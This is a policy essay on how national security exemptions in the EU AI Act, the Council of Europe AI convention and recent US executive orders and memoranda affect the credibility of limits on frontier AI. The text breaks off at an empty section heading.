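# National security exemptions and the credibility of limits on frontier AI

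## What a national security exemption is, and what makes a restriction credible

A national security exemption is any provision that frees military, defence or intelligence activity from a rule that binds others. Such provisions have long been common in trade treaties, data protection laws and arms control agreements. Governments usually include one when they restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Does anyone else have reason to rely on a limit when the state that sets it is partly exempt from it?

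The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The frontier moves whenever a developer trains something better, so a law aimed only at the most advanced models needs a measurable threshold. Many lawmakers have based it on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a statute on large AI developers, sets the threshold above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compute serves as a stand-in for capability because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

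### What governments restrict

Some rules place duties on developers. In California, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

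Review before release gives a government access to a model before the public has it. President Trump set up a voluntary version in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the Federal Register published in June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

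Export controls limit what may leave a country or reach foreigners. In AI, they have mostly covered advanced chips, but in June 2026 the US government extended them to models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts how officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

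International limits are still proposals. Belfield sketched an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this proposal, a state without a certified domestic regime could not import advanced AI chips.

Bengio and colleagues describe most AI risk management initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn practices into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and finds that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Because an exemption requires a binding rule, few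 real AI exemptions exist.

### Four forms of exemption

Suppose a law requires anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute to train a model to register it with a safety office. Its drafters could exempt the armed forces in four ways. The wording in the table is invented.

| Form | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Places the activity outside the law altogether, so no duty or reporting applies | "This Act does not apply to models trained for defence or intelligence." |
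| Derogation | Permits a departure in a stated case, usually with conditions or later review | "The defence minister may delay registration by six months and shall give a parliamentary committee the reasons." |
| Self-judging clause | Leaves the decision to the state that benefits | "A state need not register a model if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security." |
| Rule the executive may change or keep secret | Exempts nobody on its face, but lets the executive control what the rule requires | "The president shall set the registration threshold by order and may classify it." |

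A scope exclusion is the form of exemption that requires the least of the state. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes military, defence and national security systems. Where such an exclusion applies, the state doesn't have to file anything, and no office is assigned to receive filings. An outsider who finds no published rule for a military model therefore cannot tell whether it is governed by a secret rule or by none.

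Real statutes mix these forms. California's statute excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Both provisions work much like scope exclusions, and the second could let a federal agency narrow a state law through the terms of a purchase. The statute also contains something close to a derogation. A developer may redact parts of its published safety documents to protect national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the security concern allows, describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

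Self-judging clauses come from international law. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, find them in treaties on extradition, trade, investment and mutual legal assistance. These clauses let a state opt out of an obligation on its own initiative, and whether the conditions for opting out are met depends mainly on that state's view rather than a court's. Drafters have to make this explicit, with words such as "if the state considers". Even then, Schill and Briese argue, a tribunal keeps its jurisdiction and can ask whether the state acted in good faith, though it will not reassess the security interest itself. Habit can matter as much as wording. *Security Exception in WTO Law Entering a New Era* describes a "culture of restraint" in which members of the World Trade Organization traditionally avoided both invoking the security exception and challenging its use, until disputes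 over measures by the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Russia broke with it. A new treaty on AI would start without any such habit.

Executive Order 14409 is an example of the fourth form. It needs no clause exempting the government, because the government controls the rule. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered". It creates no right enforceable in court against the government, and a president can revoke it without Congress.

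### Why governments want exemptions

The most familiar reason for a national security exemption is secrecy. A public evaluation of a military model would show an adversary what the model can do and where it fails. That is a good reason not to publish the evaluation, but a state can still report it confidentially. California already requires large private developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

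Another reason for an exemption is that commanders answer for what their forces do. International criminal law can hold them liable for subordinates' war crimes that they knew about and failed to prevent. A civilian regulator who could suspend a system in the middle of an operation could change the outcome without bearing that responsibility. This is a good reason to exempt systems in the field, but a much weaker one for exempting a training run in a data centre months before any commander sees the model.

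Defence ministries can also point out that the law of armed conflict applies to their work, and that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the treaty's parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Weapons reviews overlap only partly with frontier AI rules. They assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, whereas a statute like California's also addresses models that escape their developer's control and the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

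Another reason for exemptions is the fear of falling behind rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that Executive Order 14409 frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. If that is right, a government that slows its own agencies gives up an advantage and leaves its networks more exposed, while a rival that ignores the rule suffers neither loss. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) disputes the premise that lowering safety standards improves security. It argues that general-purpose models create new ways to attack the military systems that use them and can contribute to imprecise or unlawful targeting. It adds that proper military safety procedures would have revealed these risks in pilot projects. Armed forces could in principle meet such standards under their own internal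 rules, so this argument weighs more against lax exemptions than against exemptions in general.

Schill and Briese offer a more general defence, describing a self-judging clause as a "safety valve". States accept binding obligations that they would otherwise refuse because they know they can get out if an essential interest is at stake. On this account, the alternative to a rule with an exemption is no rule at all. Schill and Briese also recognise the danger that a state will later use its discretion more widely than the other parties expected when they signed.

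### Exempt activity and covert programmes

Exempt activity is lawful even when it is secret, so a critic who objects to it has to change the rule. A covert programme breaks a commitment and hides the breach, which a critic has to find and prove. The distinction depends on how the rule is written. If a law excludes all military work, even a well-hidden military programme is not covert in this sense, because it breaks no commitment.

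A laboratory that does lawful defensive work is a hard case. Imagine a treaty that bans AI models built to break into other countries' networks but allows models that protect one's own. Protection is then a permitted purpose, meaning a use the treaty allows even though it involves the same materials or skills as the banned use. A state laboratory trains a model to find flaws in government software so that engineers can repair them. This is ordinary work; Executive Order 14409 itself creates a clearinghouse to discover software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Suppose a second team in the same building then trains a copy of the model to exploit such flaws in foreign systems, and the state keeps this secret.

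The law clearly exempts the first team's work and treats the second team's as a covert programme. An outside observer could not tell the teams apart, because both use the same chips, hold the same clearances and publish nothing. An inspector on site would also have trouble, and would need training records, a list of the systems each model practised on, and some account of who received the results.

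Allowing defensive work also makes violations harder to detect. If the treaty banned all such work, a guarded laboratory full of AI chips would be grounds for suspicion. Once defensive work is allowed, the guards, secrecy and chips all have an innocent explanation. This does not mean that defensive laboratories usually hide something, but an honest state looks the same from outside as a dishonest one and has no easy way to show that it is honest.

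### Credible to whom?

A restriction is credible to an audience that has good reason to expect it will be kept. Trust alone is not enough, because it can be misplaced. The reasons needed depend on the audience. Citizens need reason to expect that the state will obey its own law, while companies need reason to expect that officials will apply the rule evenly to them and their competitors. A rival state needs evidence that restraint is mutual, and a government can be scrupulous towards its own citizens without providing any. Whether exemptions generally weaken credibility is disputed, but the answer clearly depends on which audience is meant.

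On 4 August 2026, for example, the White House briefed leading AI companies behind closed doors on the review framework that grew out of Executive Order 14409. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Those companies had some reason to expect the reviews to happen, because they knew at least the outline of the terms and had watched the government force Anthropic's models offline in June. Because of that action, the Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only. Still, a source told Nolan that the briefing had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the tests for coverage, so even these companies could not be sure how evenly officials would apply them.

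Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework appears to omit open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan found that some observers thought this omission would spare smaller firms an obstacle, while others feared that customers would shift towards closed models that appeared to have government approval.

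Citizens had no text at all, so they could not judge whether the government was following the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and that observers had expected to see details. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Washington were still asking for answers in October. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

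*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for Chinese readers from the business news service Yicai, described the framework as unpublished, limited to closed models and voluntary in form. One news article does not show what Beijing believes, but nothing in that description or in the order itself limits what American military and intelligence agencies may build. Publishing the framework would help voters and small developers. It would not give a rival government evidence of what those agencies are training, because a rule about commercial releases is not designed to provide that.

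## Laws that leave military and national security AI out of scope

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and places duties on companies that market general-purpose models. It builds on product safety law, so most duties begin when someone sells a system, supplies it or starts to use it. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security systems from the Act. The scope of this exclusion depends on a few words, some of which are hard to apply to frontier models.

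### Article 2(3), clause by clause

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply in areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences (their powers to make rules) over national security, whatever body a state entrusts with the work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints the article beside its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI, it adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework where lethal force is concerned.

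The main exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to an activity rather than to a piece of software. If an intelligence agency buys a translation system built for civilian customers, the seller has to follow the Act, but the agency's use of it falls outside the Act, even if the agency modifies nothing.

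The word "exclusively" narrows the EU AI Act's exclusion for sellers. A provider that offers one system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one must make it comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that sells remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security. That company must meet the Act's requirements. The guidelines are not binding and mainly concern the Act's bans, but they show how the Commission interprets the exclusion.

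The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose of the work rather than on who does it. If an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live face recognition for it, the operator's work is excluded too. Security bodies are not automatically excluded, and the Commission places Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, within the Act. The Act also covers police work in general, and its definition of law enforcement, quoted alongside the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, includes preventing threats to public security. A counter-terrorism unit could do police work and national security work on the same suspect in the same week, and the Act would apply only to the police work.

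The Act normally applies to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Recital 22 explains that companies could otherwise avoid the law by running their systems abroad. The last clause of Article 2(3) lifts this rule where the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American contractor that uses AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European defence ministry therefore has no duties under the Act if the findings are used only for those purposes.

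A court can decide what counts as national security under Article 2(3), so the clause is not self-judging. But the agency or its supplier first decides whether the exclusion applies, and neither has to tell a regulator.

### How the clause was negotiated

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, proposed a compromise text that added national security to the exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and other groups endorsed, opposed the addition. It argued that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group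 that was nominally for national security but that police forces allegedly also used and abused.

These groups wanted to confine the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. They also wanted any national security exemption to be strictly necessary and proportionate. That would have replaced a scope exclusion with something close to a derogation. The governments got the broader exclusion, and the final text added "defence" and the words on the type of entity.

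The groups had also asked whether a military force that uses face and emotion recognition on a humanitarian mission is pursuing a military purpose. Recital 24 partly answers this by listing humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act. On the recital's wording, an army that uses face recognition to hand out food aid should therefore comply. Whether the Act applies is much less clear if the soldiers also look for insurgents in the food queue.

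### What the exclusion means for frontier models

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as a trained neural network, from a system, the product built around it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. As Schwab and colleagues note, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

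These duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, but the main exclusion in Article 2(3) names only "AI systems". Two nearby exclusions for research, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), name "AI systems or AI models".

Suppose a developer sells a model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. Because the developer has placed the model on the market, the duties on model providers apply in full, despite the ministry's contract. If both customers buy the same finished system, that system must also comply because it does not serve defence exclusively. The ministry's use of its copy remains outside the Act. The law is fairly settled here, and it gives the public some assurance about the model but none about its military use.

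If a developer takes a model it already sells, retrains a version only for a ministry so that it no longer refuses questions about weapons, and installs that version on a classified server, the finished system is plainly excluded, but it is unsettled whether the model inside it is too. On a literal reading, Article 2(3) excludes only systems, and selling a model to a ministry places it on the market. The developer would then still owe the duties on models, at least if the adapted version counts as a new model. If it counts as the model already on sale, the developer's existing duties might extend to it.

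A defence ministry would answer that the clause on competence is not limited to systems and protects any body that a state entrusts with national security work. It would also be odd to exempt a weapon-planning system while letting a civilian regulator demand documents on the model that runs it. The drafting history does not settle the point. In the Slovenian text of 2021, the research exclusions also named only systems. Negotiators later added models to those exclusions but not to the security exclusion, either by choice or by oversight. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer.

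If a state trains a model for its own use and never markets it, the training run would be outside the Act even if Article 2(3) did not exist. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, and a state laboratory that keeps its model does not supply it to anyone. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service.

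Using the model is different, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The Commission's guidelines treat a public authority that builds a fraud-scoring system in-house as having put it into service. A state that builds a system on its own model would therefore have a provider's duties, unless the system serves only security purposes and is exempt under Article 2(3). Recital 97 of the Act also treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this view, a state model used by both the intelligence services and the tax office could be subject to the duties on models, while one used only by the intelligence services probably would not.

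Deleting Article 2(3) would bring many military and intelligence uses under the Act, but not a secret training run in a state data centre, because the Act regulates products and the state is not selling one. A law covering such a run would need to impose a duty that begins with training.

### When a defence system moves into civilian life

A military or national security AI system loses its exclusion from the EU AI Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. Under Recital 24, that user is responsible for making the system comply with the Act, unless it already does. The Commission adds that the user must check whether the system complies before using it for the new purpose.

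Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports a dispute over whether it is enough to check military AI when it enters civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data, trained the model or chose its assumptions. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, warns that systems trained on classified or biased military data may fail civilian standards. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies that defence systems are still governed, since they must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Slijper doubts that these standards are enough for systems that keep changing.

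Armies do test software before buying it, as Gambula says, but their standards mainly establish that the product works for the army. Civilian rules on representative data also protect the people a system is used to assess. If police borrow a military system that detects suspicious movement in drone footage and use it to watch a demonstration, they become responsible for showing that it complies with the civilian rules. They are poorly placed to do this, because the training records may be classified and the police may never have seen them.

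Besliu also quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, who says the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That is true of the wording of Article 2(3), but under Recital 24 a provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply. The harder problem is detecting when a system has been transferred. The European Defence Fund has financed projects such as FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on automating the response to cyber incidents in military networks. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after a project ends. HENSOLDT, a company involved in FaRADAI, makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft electronics, but it told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had been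 deployed for civilian purposes. Her report gives stronger evidence that unregulated transfers could happen than that any have happened.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of duties on stand-alone high-risk systems the most consequential change. Many police and border systems belong to this class, so a defence system later used for such work will face fewer requirements until those duties apply. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists deadlines, the powers of supervisory authorities and mechanisms for legal clarity as the main changes, and does not include the military exclusion among them.

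### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

Shortly before the Act was drafted, the Court of Justice considered how far national security exempts states from EU law. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others had challenged laws that made telecommunications companies retain data on who contacted whom, when and from where. Governments argued that such laws served national security and so lay outside EU law. In October 2020 the Court rejected that argument and, in effect, treated national security as a ground for derogating from EU law instead. According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids states to require the general and indiscriminate retention of such data, even to safeguard national security. However, the Court allowed a state facing a serious threat to order general retention for a limited period, subject to review by a court or an independent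 body.

The judgment defined national security as a state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country's political, economic or social structures. The Court distinguished these threats from the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime, which it treated as a matter of public security. The Commission's guidelines adopt this definition for the AI Act and, drawing on later judgments, add that national security does not cover road safety or the administration of justice.

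The Court also held that EU rules on a company's activity continue to apply when the state orders that company to process data. National law governs cases where intelligence officers intercept messages themselves, without imposing duties on a company.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this. The Court reads security exceptions strictly and, on her account, limits the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act extends it to private companies through the words "regardless of the type of entity". She notes that member states first sought almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications, as a response to the judgment. The Court's case law, she argues, is part of EU primary law, which ranks above a regulation, so the exclusion would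 have to give way, though she hedges her conclusion with "arguably".

The official reply is that Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of member states, so the EU should not regulate the tools they use for it. This is a weak answer by itself, because governments relied on the same article in 2020 and lost. The EU Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security.

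A better reply is that the Court was applying EU rules that already bound telecommunications companies. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works for a security agency. If the AI Act leaves a contractor out, the contractor's government has not set aside any EU rule. Vogiatzoglou's side can point out that the directive at issue in 2020 also excluded state security, and that the Court read this exclusion narrowly. But that directive did not mention the type of entity. To follow Vogiatzoglou, the Court would have to read the AI Act against its plain wording or strike part of it down, a bigger step than it took in 2020. The exclusion seems more likely to survive for a contractor that acts for the state than for a company that the state compels to run AI on its own customers' data.

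In the second situation, data protection law would apply in any case. Vogiatzoglou stresses that the Court's limits still govern personal data, so a security agency that obtains data from an internet provider cannot escape EU law by analysing it with AI. This protects citizens against some forms of surveillance but does little about the dangers specific to frontier models, because data protection law does not address whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

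She also expects the market to limit the exclusion. Security agencies often depend on industry, and a company that serves both the police and the intelligence services would have to develop both a compliant and a non-compliant system, which may not be profitable. This argument is less convincing for frontier models, because adapting an existing model usually costs far less than training one. Schwab and colleagues report a related argument about exports, that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. They also report the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive. On that view, a ministry might receive the civilian model with its safeguards unless it paid to have them removed.

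### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, with the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence without any condition.

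Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". That is too harsh in one respect, since a party may still choose to apply the convention to its security work, and the understanding refers to its other obligations. But the exemption is broader than the AI Act's because it lacks the word "exclusively", so an activity that serves both policing and national security could qualify. According to the convention's explanatory report, the exemption also applies whatever type of entity does the work. The phrase "its national security interests" gives some support to relying on the state's own view of those interests, but the text lacks the explicit "if the state considers" that Schill and Briese look for in a self-judging clause.

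Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, does not exclude national security. People harmed by a security agency's AI could therefore still bring a human rights case. But they would first have to know the agency had used AI on them, and Article 3 does not require a state to report how it has honoured the understanding.

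The AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty other signatories, among them the United States and the United Kingdom, but no other ratifications. China and Russia had not signed.

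The EU's decision to join the convention further limits discussion of national security AI. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the EU, not its member states, should become a party. It also directs the Commission not to discuss or take any position on national security AI at meetings of the parties, which will produce recommendations on how to interpret the convention. The EU has no authority over national security. Its member states do, but they will not be parties unless this arrangement changes.

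### Exclusions elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues found that similar exclusions recur across the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, most clearly in the AI Act, but they mention this in explaining their method and give no count. They left defence and national security instruments out of the dataset because governments often keep such rules unpublished, so any total would have been too low by an unknown amount. Their finding that 22 percent of provisions are binding therefore describes only civilian AI. If a government has strict internal rules for its military models, as the United States does in directives that its executive can rewrite, the figure doesn't reflect any part of those rules that is secret.

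## US rules that the executive can change or keep secret

The United States has no counterpart to Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act because Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI from which federal agencies would need an exemption. Presidents set federal policy through executive orders and memoranda, which they can sign without a vote, classify in part and later replace. American military and intelligence agencies are largely free to act as they choose on AI, mainly because the president both writes the rules and commands the agencies.

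### The rules of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a compute threshold and to share their safety test results. It left national security systems to a separate memorandum. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service.

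Biden had issued the separate memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* reported that it called for a framework to govern AI and manage its risks in national security work. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI. For instance, agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Several of the prohibitions restated existing law, but the nuclear weapons rule was a policy choice.

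For high-impact uses, the framework set minimum practices, such as testing a system and assessing its risks before use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would, for example, seriously obstruct critical operations. Each such derogation left a record inside the government.

NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after the 2023 order was revoked. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. That guidance presumably includes the framework and its list of prohibited uses. If so, anyone in the US or abroad who relied on the list could do so for less than 20 months. Congress did not vote on either repeal.

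### Executive Order 14409 step by step

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mainly concerns companies' models rather than the government's own. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review process.

The process starts with the classified benchmark, and agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review under the order. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security.

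The NSA director then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so the agency that judges how dangerous a model would be in the hands of hackers has its own reasons to want the model.

A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can offer the government early access for up to 30 days, and the government helps select the trusted partners that receive the model next. The order provides for conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and "use" during this period but does not specify them. It also does not specify how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public does.

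Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The disclaimer covers only section 3, so officials keep whatever powers they hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's models.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

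### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

The first visible test came before the framework existed. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Officials completed the framework, which is still unpublished, in early August.

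Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, recounts this sequence and argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. Conner says the administration now determines which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together do. He relies most on the June export order, which he reads as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse a request.

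The administration's answer is in Executive Order 14409, which calls the framework voluntary, disclaims licensing and says the government refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The administration is right about the legal form, because a licensing law makes it an offence to act without a licence and the order creates no such offence. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaching the order.

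Conner is more convincing on what happens in practice. Two weeks after a competitor lost access to its own market, OpenAI held back a launch it wanted to be open for 12 days, until officials agreed. However, this is only one release, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, including its own government contracts. We would need to see a developer openly decline a request, and how officials responded, to know whether the framework is voluntary.

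Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He objects to the government doing so in secret and without limits. He points out that under the present arrangement, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These remedies would constrain how the government regulates models, but not what its own agencies do with the models they see first.

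### NSPM-11: adoption and control over suppliers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from NSM-25 as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says competitors have used military AI with little regard for human oversight.

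NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their procurement so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Where a commercial product does not suit a mission, agencies may customise one or develop their own. The memorandum also orders a roadmap for high-security computing facilities that can run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". It permits agencies to train a frontier model but does not order them to, and the facilities in the roadmap could help them do so.

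Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A military customer has good reason to demand this, because a supplier could endanger the people relying on a targeting system by switching it off during a battle or changing its behavior with a careless update.

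The scope of this bar is less clear. On a narrow reading, it covers only technical means such as a remote off switch. But a usage policy that forbids autonomous weapons also "prevents use" in a sense, and the memorandum tells agencies to meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". An official could cite that wording to justify excluding suppliers with usage policies.

Agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head may waive it for up to one year, for instance for an urgent operational need or a testing arrangement, and must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. NSM-25 waivers allowed an agency to skip a precaution, while NSPM-11 waivers allow it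 to keep a supplier that it would otherwise have to drop. Reports on both kinds of waiver stay within the executive branch.

### NSPM-11: safeguards

NSPM-11 also requires the systems that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Agencies must test and validate their systems, and the NSA and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to draft common methods for doing so. A joint strategy on AI risk, due by the same deadline, was to set baseline security practices for the whole national security enterprise. The memorandum also orders staff training and prioritizes research on reliability and control.

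It bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". All use must respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for this at every level, and they must review their guidance every year as the technology changes.

The memorandum also ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy should include reporting requirements and match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. If officials took that instruction seriously, security agencies would have to follow many of the civilian rules, which the EU AI Act does not attempt to require. Some outside groups approved of the memorandum. For example, Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the order to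 update military AI policies and the plans for recruiting technical talent.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments to rights as "lip service". That criticism is too strong for the testing requirements, which assign named officials specific work by a deadline. It is fairer for the surveillance commitment, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. If an agency may lawfully buy location data on millions of people, the ban does not stop it from using a frontier model to work out where each of them sleeps, worships or sees a doctor.

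The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so it contains no replacement for the old framework's requirement of a human in the loop. NSPM-11 orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which may contain an equivalent or stricter rule, but readers without a clearance can't check. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it came with a public list of things agencies would not do.

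### The documents due in September and October

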